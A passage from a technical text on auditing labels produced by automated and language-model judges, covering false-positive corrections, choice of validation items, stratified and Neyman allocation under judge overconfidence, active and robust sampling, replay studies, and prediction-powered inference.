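When violations are rare, harmless items vastly outnumber them, so even a tiny false positive rate can substantially inflate the measured prevalence. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a true prevalence of 0.1% and a reviewer who catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, which is 90% too high, and about half of the flagged items are harmless. If the reviewer caught every violation, the estimate would be almost exactly twice the true value.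 As the true rate falls, the relative overstatement from false positives grows without limit, while missed violations can lower the estimate by at most the share missed.

Suppose the expert in a label audit reverses 90% of the wrong labels and mistakenly reverses 1% of the right ones. The measured error rate in the running example would be 3.4% instead of 2.7%. For high-confidence labels it would be 1.9% instead of 1%, and about half of the reversals there would be mistakes. The expert's mistakes therefore distort the estimate most in the group with the fewest wrong labels, where each mistaken reversal also has the largest weight.

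Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, first published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (θ_L − f)/(r − f).

In Pinterest's example, the formula gives (0.1899% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%, the true value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) use the same formula to correct results from language-model judges.

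The correction works only if the project knows r and f accurately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, as happens when a reviewer does little better than guess. It can also give impossible answers, such as negative frequencies. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's estimates of how often models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For films, only three human labels were available to estimate one of the two error rates, and three of the four corrected estimates were negative.

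*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which an automated judge reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. With θ_L at zero, the formula can't give a positive result, so it can't recover any of the 23 defects.

A corrected estimate also needs a wider interval, because r and f are themselves estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of reviews of scientific papers, redraws both the data and the two error rates 10,000 times and applies the correction each time. For a rare outcome, most of the added uncertainty comes from f, and estimating a small f takes many items known to be harmless. In the running example, estimating a false positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.2 points would take about 2,500 correct labels, more than twice the number of checks in the audit.

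Pinterest therefore publishes the uncorrected figure by default. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human results approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. When prevalence appears to jump, experts re-examine the violations that most influenced the estimate.

A similar second look would suit a label audit. With the 589, 263 and 148 checks from Neyman allocation, an expert with these error rates would reverse about 56 labels. If a second, more careful expert re-examined those 56 and caught every mistaken reversal, the estimate would fall from 3.4% to about 2.4%. That is slightly too low, because nobody would have found the errors the first expert missed, but it is much closer to 2.7% for very little extra work.

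### Where the validation items should come from

The correction requires the r and f that apply to the population being measured. Reviewers make more mistakes on hard items, so the error rates depend on how many hard items the validation set contains.

Pinterest compares reviewers on a set of expert-labelled items. Tian, Paine and colleagues explain that the set deliberately includes extra rare and difficult content, and its adult-content section has a balance of violations and harmless items. On that section, Gemini 2.5 Pro with one prompt wrongly flagged harmless items at a rate 47.7 percentage points higher than a single human reviewer did. This difference helps Pinterest choose between reviewers, but a model that wrongly flagged nearly half of ordinary content would be useless for measuring a rare violation. Gemini's false positive rate on everyday content is presumably far lower.

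The choice of validation items can greatly change a prevalence estimate. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of borderline harmless items and 0.05% of ordinary ones, and that 2% of views of harmless content go to borderline items. The reviewer's false positive rate across those views is then about 0.15%, but a validation set in which half of the harmless items are borderline would put it at about 2.5%. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the reviewer catches 90% of violations, the measured prevalence is 0.24%. Correcting it with the 0.15% rate gives 0.1%, while using the 2.5% rate gives −2.6%.

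Dobi and colleagues avoid the problem by sending a random subset of each day's sampled items to human reviewers and weighting the results by the same 1/p as the main estimate. The error rates then reflect the content users saw. A label audit can do the same by having a second expert recheck a random share of the audited labels, including those the first expert left unchanged. Each rechecked label's weight is then one divided by the product of its audit probability and its chance of a recheck. The second expert should not see the first verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the human reviewers' form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this would have biased their answers towards that verdict.

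## When the judge's confidence misdirects the audit

Neyman allocation and the square-root rule both need error rates, which nobody knows before the audit. An auditor can estimate them from the judge's confidence, since every label already has a score. If a group of labels has an average confidence of 99.9%, the auditor can assume that 0.1% of them are wrong and put that figure into the formula. This assigns few checks to the labels with the highest confidence, including the wrong ones.

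*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sorts a language model's responses into strata by the judge's confidence and describes two ways to divide human labels among the strata. One is proportional allocation. The other allocates labels according to an estimate of each stratum's uncertainty, computed from items that only the judge has labelled.

The weighted estimate stays unbiased as long as every label has some chance of being audited, but a misdirected audit increases its variance. With few checks in a neglected group, the estimate depends heavily on whether the expert happens to find two errors there or five.

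### What overconfidence costs in the running example

Suppose the judge's confidence implies an error rate of 0.1% for the high-confidence group, where the true rate is 1%, and is accurate for the other two groups. Neyman's formula then gives the three groups 313, 440 and 247 checks, instead of the 589, 263 and 148 that the true rates would give. The resulting standard error is 0.498 percentage points, and the variance is 35% above the optimum. Proportional allocation has a standard error of 0.494 points, so with this tenfold mistake Neyman allocation is no better than proportional allocation.

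If the true rate in the high-confidence group were 3%, the same split would give a standard error of 0.80 points, compared with 0.63 for proportional allocation. The variance would be 61% higher, and a simple random audit of about 640 labels would have been just as precise.

An auditor may not notice the problem. If the true error rate is 1%, an audit that checks 313 high-confidence labels has about a 4% chance of finding no errors, compared with 0.3% for one that checks 589. An audit that finds none falls into the zero-error trap described earlier.

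When the assumed standard deviation is wrong for only one group, the loss has a simple formula. Let A be that group's share of the labels times its true standard deviation, and let B be the sum of the same products for the other groups. Let r be the assumed standard deviation divided by the true one. Substituting the resulting counts into the variance gives

n × variance = A² + B² + AB(r + 1/r).

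This is smallest when r is 1. Here A is 0.0796 and B is 0.0556. The value of r is 0.32 because a tenfold mistake in a small error rate causes only about a threefold mistake in the standard deviation.

The formula gives the same result for r and 1/r, so overstating the standard deviation threefold raises the variance as much as understating it threefold. But the standard deviation of a yes/no outcome can't exceed 0.5, so in this example r can't go much above 5. Even if the judge implied a 50% error rate for the high-confidence group, the variance would be only 34% above that of proportional allocation. Overconfidence has no such limit, because r approaches zero as the judge's confidence approaches 100%. If the judge implied an error rate of 0.01%, the variance would be 2.2 times that of proportional allocation.

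Recent models can be badly overconfident. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, and all eight had mean confidence above their accuracy. The gap was 10.1 percentage points for the best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, and 59.6 points for the worst.

The ideal allocation may also improve the estimate very little. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, about 81% of which were correct. With 200 checks, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. Giving every confidence stratum the same number of checks raised the error to 4.56 points. In a case like this, an auditor who relied on the judge's confidence would risk a much larger error for the chance to reduce it by 0.05 points.

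### Active testing

An early demonstration of the problem came from image classification. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, set out to measure a trained model's performance from as few labelled test images as possible. Their method picks test images one at a time, favouring those on which it expects the model to do badly, and weights the results to remove the bias. If q is the probability with which the method chose the m-th of M images from a test set of N, that image's result has weight

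1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

With uniform sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. An image that the method was unlikely to choose gets a larger weight.

The performance measure was cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The method has to estimate this loss before anyone has labelled the image. The easiest estimate to compute is the model's predictive entropy, which is calculated from its own probabilities. Suppose a model choosing between two classes gives them probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%. Its predictive entropy is 0.008, but if the less likely class is correct, its loss is 6.9, nearly 900 times as much.

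Kossen and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on only 250 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Choosing test images by the ResNet's own entropy gave less accurate estimates than choosing them uniformly at random. The researchers suggest that ordinary neural networks struggle to represent what they have not learned. The mechanism is clearest on another dataset, CIFAR-100, where predictive entropy understated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude.

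Other guides did much better on the same clothing pictures. A ResNet retrained regularly on the newly labelled test images beat uniform sampling, as did an ensemble of separately trained ResNets whose predictions are averaged. The best guide was a random forest, a simple model made of many decision trees. The paper attributes its success to biases that differ from the ResNet's, which helped it find the ResNet's mistakes.

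Guiding a test by the model's own uncertainty sometimes works. Kossen and colleagues chose a Bayesian neural network for its well-calibrated uncertainty, and on handwritten digits, using that uncertainty to guide the network's test worked better than uniform sampling. With full-sized training sets, ensembles cut the number of labels needed to about a quarter on the easier image datasets and about half on CIFAR-100.

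The danger is probably smaller for a label audit than the Fashion-MNIST failure suggests. Cross-entropy penalises a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one, whereas an audit counts every wrong label once. Equally misleading confidence scores would therefore harm an error-rate estimate less, though they could still make the audit worse than one that samples at random.

### Why the guide must be able to disagree with the judge

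A judge's confidence can't reveal errors the judge hasn't recognised. If the judge labels a reply harmless with 99.9% confidence, it estimates a 0.1% chance of error, whatever the reply contains. A second model that rates the reply as probably harmful would put that chance above 50%. Kossen and colleagues make the same point about using a model to guide its own test. The guide's predictions can never differ from the model's, so the test depends entirely on the model's uncertainty being right.

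A second judge can label all the accepted items, and the auditor can put the labels it disagrees with in a separate stratum. Suppose that among the 80,000 high-confidence labels in the running example, the second judge disagrees with 40% of the wrong labels and 1% of the right ones. It disagrees with 1,112 labels in total, of which 29% are wrong. The error rate among the remaining 78,888 falls to 0.6%. With Neyman allocation over the four resulting strata, the standard error falls from 0.428 to 0.386 points.

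That gain depends on the two judges making different mistakes, and the three models compared with Jev earlier nearly always shared its most confident errors. If the second judge in the running example disagreed with only 4% of the wrong high-confidence labels and still disagreed with 1% of the right ones, the standard error would be 0.426 points, almost exactly the same as without a second judge.

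How much the guide differs from the judge seems to matter more than how good the guide is. When Kossen and colleagues compared guides for an image classifier, an ensemble of five ResNet-18s did better than a larger ResNet-50. For a language-model judge, a model from another family or a simple classifier trained on past audit results is a more promising guide than a larger version of the same model. Asking the same judge several times is probably a poor substitute for an ensemble, because the repeated answers all come from one training run.

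An auditor can safely use a second judge that shares the first one's blind spots to form strata, as long as the error rates come only from expert checks. But if the auditor treats agreement between the judges as proof that a label is right and stops checking those labels, the audit will miss the errors that both judges make.

### Minimum probabilities and mixtures

Giving every label a minimum audit probability is a simple protection. Kossen and colleagues never let an item's chance of selection fall below 0.2 times its chance under uniform sampling. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) works out the best allocation subject to such minimums. Each stratum gets the larger of its minimum and a share proportional to its size times its standard deviation, with the shares scaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

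A low minimum protects only against extreme mistakes. In the running example, a minimum of 0.2 times the proportional allocation would guarantee the high-confidence group 160 checks. The allocation based on the judge's misleading confidence already gives that group 313, so this minimum would have no effect.

Mixing gives better protection. The auditor spends a fraction t of the checks in proportion to stratum size and divides the rest by the judge's confidence. Stratum h then gets at least tnW_h checks, where W_h is its share of the labels. Its contribution to the variance therefore satisfies

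W_h²S_h²/n_h ≤ W_h²S_h²/(tnW_h) = (1/t) × W_hS_h²/n.

The last factor, W_hS_h²/n, is what the stratum would contribute under proportional allocation. Adding up the strata shows that the variance of the mixed audit is at most 1/t times that of a proportional audit, however misleading the judge's confidence is. By the same reasoning, it is at most 1/(1 − t) times the variance of the judge-based allocation. With t = ½, the mixed audit has at most twice the variance of the better of the two.

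In practice, the loss is usually far smaller. An equal mix of the proportional and misled allocations gives the three groups 556, 295 and 149 checks. The table shows standard errors, in percentage points, for three possible error rates in the high-confidence group. The judge's confidence implies an error rate of 0.1% for that group in all three cases.

| True error rate at high confidence | Best possible split | Split based on the judge | Proportional | Half of each |
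|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.415 | 0.285 |
| 1% | 0.428 | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.429 |
| 3% | 0.607 | 0.801 | 0.630 | 0.636 |

The variance of the mixed audit is within 1% of the optimum at a true rate of 1%, and 2% above that of proportional allocation at a true rate of 3%. When the judge's confidence is accurate, mixing raises the variance by 24% compared with trusting the judge completely, but the variance is still less than half that of proportional allocation. Giving up mixing's protection against misplaced confidence would be hard to justify unless earlier audits had shown the judge to be well calibrated.

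Mixing also helps if the judge's reported confidence is 100% for every label in the high-confidence group. Neyman's formula would then give the group no checks, and the estimate would be biased. With an equal mix, the group still gets 400 checks, so the estimate is unbiased. At a true error rate of 3%, its variance is 30% higher than under proportional allocation.

When every label has its own audit probability, mixing in uniform checks limits the weights. Suppose an auditor with 1,000 checks for 100,000 labels makes the probabilities proportional to the judge's uncertainty. A label with a hundredth of the average uncertainty then has a 0.01% chance of an audit. If the expert checks it and finds it wrong, the estimated error rate rises by 10 percentage points. If half the checks are uniform, every label has at least a 0.5% chance, so a single error can move the estimate by at most 0.2 points.

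*Active Statistical Inference*, whose mixed rule appeared earlier, uses past data, where available, to choose the mixing proportion that would have given the lowest variance. Without past data, it suggests equal parts when labels arrive one at a time. Mixing has since become routine. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, for example, includes it in its main algorithm.

### Taking error rates from expert checks

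The direct way to avoid the circularity is to replace the judge's implied error rates with rates estimated from expert checks. A small pilot can expose gross overconfidence, though it can't measure a low error rate precisely. If the judge implies a 0.1% error rate but the true rate is 3%, 100 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, compared with about 10% if the implied rate is correct.

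A pilot can also improve the allocation when it finds no errors. With the half-error adjustment described earlier, 100 clean checks still give an estimated error rate five times the one implied by the judge's confidence. An allocation based on that estimate would give the high-confidence group 502 of the 1,000 checks. At a true rate of 1%, the standard error would be 0.434 points, close to the optimum of 0.428. But reusing the pilot's labels in the final estimate can introduce some bias, which is measured in the next section.

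Lin and colleagues avoid a separate pilot by letting every check improve the allocation of the next. Their method, ATLAS, audits the existing labels in a fixed dataset. To estimate an error rate, it works as follows:

1. It groups the labels into strata by category and, where useful, by other recorded details. For wildlife photographs from Kenya, it used the species on the label and the camera station.
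2. Before each check, it predicts the error rate in every stratum from the expert verdicts so far. A statistical model lets strata with few checks borrow information from similar ones.
3. It chooses a stratum at random, using a mix of two sets of probabilities. One is proportional to the number of unchecked labels in each stratum, and the other to that number times the predicted standard deviation. An expert then checks a random label from the chosen stratum.
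4. It compares the verdict e with the stratum's predicted error rate ê and computes Z = R̂ + M/(Nπ) × (e − ê). Here R̂ is the error rate predicted for the whole dataset, M is the number of unchecked labels in the stratum and π is the probability of choosing that stratum.

Each Z is an unbiased estimate of the dataset's error rate, however bad the predictions are. Poor predictions only raise the variance, by an amount that depends on the squared prediction error in each stratum. ATLAS combines the values of Z into a confidence interval that remains valid no matter when the auditor stops.

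Lin and colleagues replayed such audits 100 times on each of four datasets with corrected labels. They counted the checks needed to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. On the Kenyan photographs, the median was 603 checks with the guided allocation and 814 with random sampling, a saving of 26%. The saving was 19% on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labelled by crowd workers, 9% on a corrected version of ImageNet, and 4% on CleanCoNLL, a collection of news text with labelled names. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are small when strata have similar error rates.

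The same experiments included an older method that chose labels in direct proportion to their predicted chance of error. On the Kenyan photographs and CIFAR-10N, it typically failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks. A version that sampled uniformly needed a median of 2,016 checks on the photographs and 2,404 on CIFAR-10N. The uniform version also used the predictions to reduce its variance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling rule. The result still fits the earlier finding that sampling in direct proportion to predicted error is a poor choice.

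### Robust sampling

A fixed half-and-half mix ignores how good the guide is. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mix from data.

To estimate an average, such as the share of headlines that contain misinformation, that framework uses an estimator described earlier, which starts from a guess for every item and corrects the guesses with weighted expert labels. Here the guess fᵢ is a model's prediction, and Yᵢ is the expert's label. The part of the variance that depends on the sampling rule is proportional to the sum of (Yᵢ − fᵢ)²/πᵢ. For yes/no labels, (Yᵢ − fᵢ)² is 1 when the model's label is wrong and 0 when it is right, so choosing the πᵢ is the same problem as in a label audit.

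The method interpolates between a rule based on the model's uncertainty and uniform sampling, along either a linear or a geometric path. The parameter ρ runs from 0 for the uncertainty-based rule to 1 for uniform sampling, and the expected number of labels is the same throughout. On the linear path, ρ is the proportion of uniform sampling. The geometric path raises each uncertainty-based probability to the power 1 − ρ, which shrinks the differences between high and low probabilities, and then rescales the results to fit the budget. If the original probabilities are proportional to the estimated chance of error, the geometric path gives the square-root rule at ρ = 0.5.

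The halfway point of the geometric path for the misled allocation in the running example gives about 576, 296 and 128 checks. Its variance is within 1% of the optimum if the true error rate at high confidence is 1%, and equals that of proportional allocation if the rate is 3%. Li and colleagues recommend the geometric path, which did best of the three kinds of path they compared on survey data.

Choosing ρ requires an estimate ê² of the expected squared error for each item. This estimate comes from past data or from a "burn-in", an initial batch in which experts label every item. The simplest version searches for the ρ that minimises Σ ê²ᵢ/πᵢ.

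That search is useless if the uncertainty-based probabilities come from the same error estimates. If πᵢ is proportional to êᵢ, then ρ = 0 always minimises the sum, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The audit would then rely entirely on the estimates, however bad they were, because the search uses no independent information about their accuracy.

Li and colleagues therefore assume that the error estimates may be wrong and choose the ρ with the best worst case. They let each ê²ᵢ be off by some amount εᵢ, with the square root of Σ εᵢ² limited to a constant c. The worst choice of εᵢ adds c√(Σ 1/πᵢ²) to the sum, so the method minimises

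Σ ê²ᵢ/πᵢ + c√(Σ 1/πᵢ²).

The added term penalises small sampling probabilities regardless of the model's estimates for those items, and it is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. A larger c therefore pushes the rule towards uniform sampling. The method sets c by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-out parts of the labelled data. When the burn-in was short and the error estimates were poor, cross-validation gave a large c, and sampling stayed close to uniform. As the burn-in grew, sampling moved towards the uncertainty-based rule.

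The paper proves that the variance is no higher than with either uniform or uncertainty-based sampling if the chosen ρ approaches the best value on the path as the dataset grows. It does so if the error estimates become accurate, the probabilities stay above some minimum, and the best ρ is unique, which is true for all three paths. The accuracy condition is the weak point because the method is meant for cases where error estimates are poor. The evidence that it works in those cases comes from experiments.

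One experiment reused the post-election survey on Joe Biden's messaging, and another estimated the relationship between age and income in Californian census data. On the survey, when there was little data for estimating errors, uncertainty-based sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, and the robust method was at least as good as either. Three more experiments used GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence to study political bias, politeness and misinformation in text. The uncertainty-based method often produced wide intervals because GPT-4o was overconfident, and the robust method was essentially never worse than the alternatives.

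In a constructed example with a budget of 1,400 labels, the error estimates were half the true size in one region of the data and a quarter too high elsewhere. Uncertainty-based sampling was as precise as 1,213 uniformly sampled labels, a loss of 13.3%. The robust method was as precise as 1,491, a gain of 6.5%, and a version of it that allowed for mistakes only in the region with underestimated errors reached 1,495. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of the allowed mistakes can leave the method too close to uniform sampling or too far from it. These comparisons are all with uniform sampling, so they don't establish an advantage over ordinary stratification, which the next section examines.

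Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, replace the path with a flexible curve. Their method, OPAL, learns how the chance of labelling an item should vary with the model's uncertainty, and the curve's smoothness limits the influence of any single bad score. One test compared how common an enlarged heart was in older and younger patients, using chest X-rays and a budget of 10–20% of the labels. OPAL was more precise than an equal mix of uncertainty-based and uniform sampling. Part of this gain may come from designing OPAL's sample to estimate the ratio between the two groups, which the mix was not designed to do.

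OPAL still measures uncertainty with the model's own predicted probabilities. Smoothing can correct for scattered bad scores, but the curve cannot show that the model is confidently wrong about a whole category of items.

The burn-in used in robust sampling can reveal such a category, but only if it contains enough errors. In the running example, a burn-in of 200 random labels would contain about five wrong ones, and only one or two would have high confidence. That is too few to estimate how errors vary from label to label. For an audit of 1,000 checks with errors this rare, a fixed half-and-half mix is probably better, because its limit on the variance doesn't depend on any estimate of the errors.

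## What replays on human-labelled data show

The formulas above give the precision of a design when the true error rates are known. A replay tests a design on real data. Researchers take a dataset in which people have labelled every item, hide the labels, and reveal only the ones the design selects. They compare the resulting estimate with the true value for the whole dataset, and repeat this thousands of times with new random draws.

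In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Yang Liu, Ran Zou, Zhengtao Gui and Chao Xue (October 2026) replayed most of the methods described so far. They added one refinement at a time, so each gain or loss can be traced to a single step.

### The data and the reference design

Three of the datasets record which of two chatbot replies people preferred. AlpacaFarm has 648 pairs, Chatbot Arena has 2,870 contests between a GPT-4 model and another model, and HelpSteer3 has 2,017 pairs from four kinds of task. The researchers estimated the average preference for one side in each dataset and, for Chatbot Arena, also how GPT-4's results against Claude models differed from its results against GPT-3.5. Two open models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8, scored every pair, which gives eight combinations of target and judge.

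The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, covers 19 question-answering systems. Each answered the same 1,000 questions and cited evidence, and five human raters decided by majority whether the evidence supported the answer. The judge was an automatic scorer called AutoAIS. The goal was to estimate the share of each system's answers that people considered supported.

The main audit size was a quarter of the items. In the reference design, the researchers sorted items by the judge's score, divided them into ten equal strata, and checked the same share of each. For a question-answering system, that meant checking 25 of the 100 answers in each stratum. They measured performance by mean squared error (MSE), the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias.

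### What the strata gained

On the preference data, the reference design had an MSE 7–38% lower than a sample of the same size without score strata. The gain was larger on AttributedQA, where ten strata lowered the MSE by 32–66% with 50 labels per system. Those 50 labels gave estimates about as accurate as roughly 72 to 135 labels drawn at random would give. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the preference pairs or answers, the gain disappeared.

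A few strata were enough to get much of the benefit. Using two strata lowered the MSE on AttributedQA by 16–62%. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores and 100 labels, five score bands per task did slightly better than ten, because ten bands across four tasks made 40 strata and left 30 of them with only two labels each.

### Allocating checks by the judge's scores

The researchers next used the same scores to decide how many checks each stratum gets. If the judge's average score in a stratum is s̄, the implied variance of a yes/no label is s̄(1 − s̄), and they put its square root into Neyman's formula.

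Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. The effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, 250 checks were as accurate as about 400 proportionally allocated ones, and in the worst case as about 160. On the preference data, the MSE fell by 3% and 7% for the two HelpSteer3 combinations. It changed by between −0.4% and +3.9% for the other six, where even the best possible allocation would have lowered it by only 1–3%.

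The best result came from a system called RTR-2. In each of its five lowest-scoring strata, every answer had the same human label, so checks there were almost redundant. Allocation based on the judge's scores correctly moved most of those checks to other strata.

The worst result came from the Post + rerank system. AutoAIS scored the answers in its top stratum at almost 1, implying that nearly all were supported, but human raters found only 77% supported. The allocation rule cut the checks in that stratum from 25 to 5. The stratum held 100 answers, so its contribution to the variance was proportional to 1/n − 1/100, where n is the number of checks. That quantity rose from 0.03 to 0.19, a more than sixfold increase that the reductions in other strata did not offset.

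The second-worst result, a 51% increase, came from RTR + rerank. Both this system and the worst-performing one had used AutoAIS itself to rerank their candidates, which is probably why they did so badly. Picking the candidates that a judge scores highest also picks the ones it overrates. Accepting labels because the judge was confident selects them in much the same way, so the accepted labels are likely to show some of this overconfidence.

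Allocating a small share of the checks proportionally removed most of the increase in error. In a later experiment, the researchers allocated a fifth of the checks this way and the rest by the judge's scores. The table shows the change in MSE relative to fully proportional allocation.

| System | All checks allocated by the judge's scores | One fifth proportional, the rest by the judge's scores |
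|---|---|---|
| Post + rerank | +72% | +25% |
| RTR + rerank | +51% | +15% |
| Post-4 | +9% | −7% |
| Post-7 | −33% | −34% |
| RTR-2 | −50% | −51% |

This mix gave a lower MSE than proportional allocation for 17 of the 19 systems and preserved the largest gains. This is good evidence for mixing, although the two reranking systems would have needed a larger proportional share.

Allocating all the checks by the judge's scores lowered the MSE for most systems but made the audit worse at picking the best one. At 250 labels per system, it identified the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of replays, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. At 100 labels, the rates were 85.8% and 89.9%. The best system was RTR + rerank, one of the two whose estimates had become much less precise. A project that uses audits to choose between judges could run into the same problem.

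### Making the judge more or less confident

To test whether overconfidence caused the losses, the researchers changed only the judges' probabilities. They raised each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divided by the total. A T of 0.5 sharpens a probability of 80% to 94%, and a T of 2 softens it to 67%.

Sharpening raised the MSE in 26 of the 27 combinations of target and judge. Softening lowered it in 20, and in 25 it moved the allocation closer to proportional. In one of those 20, the average scores became less accurate and the MSE still fell, so softening can help simply by evening out the allocation. (The combinations share data, so they are not 27 independent tests.)

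Softening would also work in the running example. Suppose again that the judge implies an error rate of 0.1% for the high-confidence group, where the true rate is 1%. With T = 2, the allocation changes from 313, 440 and 247 checks to 622, 272 and 106, and the standard error falls from 0.498 to 0.432 percentage points. If the true rate were 3%, the standard error would be 0.619, slightly better than with proportional allocation. Softening is about as good as the half-and-half mix, but it has no guaranteed limit on the loss, because a confidence of 100% stays at 100% after softening.

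### Reusing pilot labels

A pilot can show where the judge is wrong, but the auditor then has to decide how its labels enter the final estimate. Suppose a stratum has N items. The pilot checks m of them and finds an average of a, and the second wave checks q of the remaining N − m and finds an average of b. The researchers compared three estimates of the stratum's average:

- Pooling treats all the checks alike: (ma + qb)/(m + q).
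- Completion lets the pilot labels count only for themselves and uses the second wave for everything else: (ma + (N − m)b)/N.
- Composite is a weighted average of a and the completion estimate, with weights fixed before the pilot.

If q is also fixed in advance, pooling is unbiased. But if the pilot's results determine q, they also determine the pilot's weight, m/(m + q). This causes the bias in the zero-error trap. In the replays, the bias reached 1.83 percentage points.

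Completion and composite stay unbiased but lose precision. Under proportional allocation, completion had an MSE about 19% higher than the reference, because the pilot used a fifth of the budget and its labels provided no information about the unchecked items. Completion can do far worse when errors are rare. If a pilot of 100 high-confidence labels in the running example found no errors and led to only ten more checks, each error found among those ten would add 7,990 to the estimated total.

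The researchers then allocated the second wave of checks according to each stratum's size and the square root of the standard deviation of the judge's errors in the pilot. They took the square root to keep a small pilot from distorting the allocation too much. Compared with a one-stage proportional audit, pooling lowered the MSE for 14 of the 19 question-answering systems, composite for one, and completion for none.

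So the biased estimate was the most accurate, but the pilot's results did not help in allocating the second wave. Allocating it by the judge's scores alone gave a lower MSE for all 19 systems. The table compares several allocation rules, all with pooling.

| Rule for the second wave | Systems with lower MSE than the judge's scores alone | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | – | 93.8–95.1% |
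| Pilot results | 0 of 19 | 75.2–91.2% |
| Half pilot results, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 92.2–94.0% |
| Half pilot results, half judge's scores | 17 of 19 | 88.1–93.5% |

Averaging the pilot-based and judge-based allocations did best, with a median MSE 7.4% below that of the judge's scores alone. But it lowered the MSE in only one of the eight preference combinations, so the result may be specific to AttributedQA.

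The last column shows how often the usual normal interval contained the true value. With pilot-based allocation and pooling, some nominal 95% intervals missed it a quarter of the time. Bias was only part of the cause. Composite and its variance estimate were both unbiased, yet its intervals contained the true value in only 85–93% of replays. The median variance estimate was only 55–75% of the true variance, and occasional huge estimates brought the average up to the right level. When the researchers substituted the true variance, coverage rose to 94–95%.

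Small samples gave unreliable intervals even without a pilot. With 100 labels for Post + rerank, allocated by the judge's scores, the intervals covered the true value only 85.5% of the time. An auditor who wants a reliable interval should therefore fix the allocation in advance and avoid very small strata. These replays used only normal intervals, so they do not show whether the Jeffreys intervals described earlier would have had better coverage.

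### Item-level sampling against plain strata

The robust sampling of Li and colleagues, which interpolates between uniform and uncertainty-based probabilities, is meant to be no worse than uniform sampling. In the replays, it mostly met that aim. On AttributedQA, it had a lower MSE than a uniform version with the same pilot and estimator for 18 of 19 systems. But it beat the plain stratified mean for only four of the 19, and in none of the eight preference combinations.

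The difference comes from the choice of baseline. On AttributedQA, the uniform version's MSE was 12–32% higher than the stratified mean's, so a method could easily beat the uniform version and still lose to the stratified mean. A version of active inference with a hard limit on the number of labels beat the stratified mean for seven systems. Robust sampling fixes only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded its budget in about 48% of runs. Adjusting for the number of labels actually used did not change either count.

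The researchers also tried using the judge's predictions to set each item's selection probability within a stratum, with proportional allocation between strata. The simpler of two such methods changed the MSE by between −5% and +2%. Once the strata capture most of the information in a score, separate probabilities for each item add little.

### Prediction-powered correction

The judge's scores can also improve the estimate after the experts have finished labelling. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average score over all items and corrects it using the judge's average error on a sample that people have labelled.

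Suppose a judge approves 90% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it approves 92% and experts approve 80%, so its approval rate is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 from 90 gives a corrected estimate of 78%. The same estimate comes from adjusting the experts' rate. By the judge's scores, the sample was two points better than the full set, so the experts' 80% is lowered to 78%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the usual formula, which includes a weight λ for how far to rely on the judge. If f is the judge's prediction and y the human label, the estimate is

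θ̂ = λ × (average of f over the unlabelled items) + (average of y − λf over the labelled items).

Setting λ = 0 gives the plain human average, and λ = 1 gives the full correction. The estimator is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, like the earlier one that starts from a guess for each label. When unlabelled items are plentiful, the best λ is the slope from a regression of y on f, which reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between y and f.

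A weak judge can make the estimate less precise if λ is badly chosen. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports a deforestation test with a deliberately poor model. The corrected estimate needed 40 human labels to reject a hypothesis that human labels alone could reject with 35. Estimating λ from the data guards against this but adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that one such method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.35 for n = 20 labels and 0.14 for n = 100.

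*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction separately in each stratum, with a separate λ for each. This suits a judge that scores one kind of item too high and another too low. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues formed ten strata from the judge's predictions and allocated the human labels either proportionally or by the judge's confidence. They prove that, for the same λ and proportional allocation, the large-sample variance is never higher than without strata.

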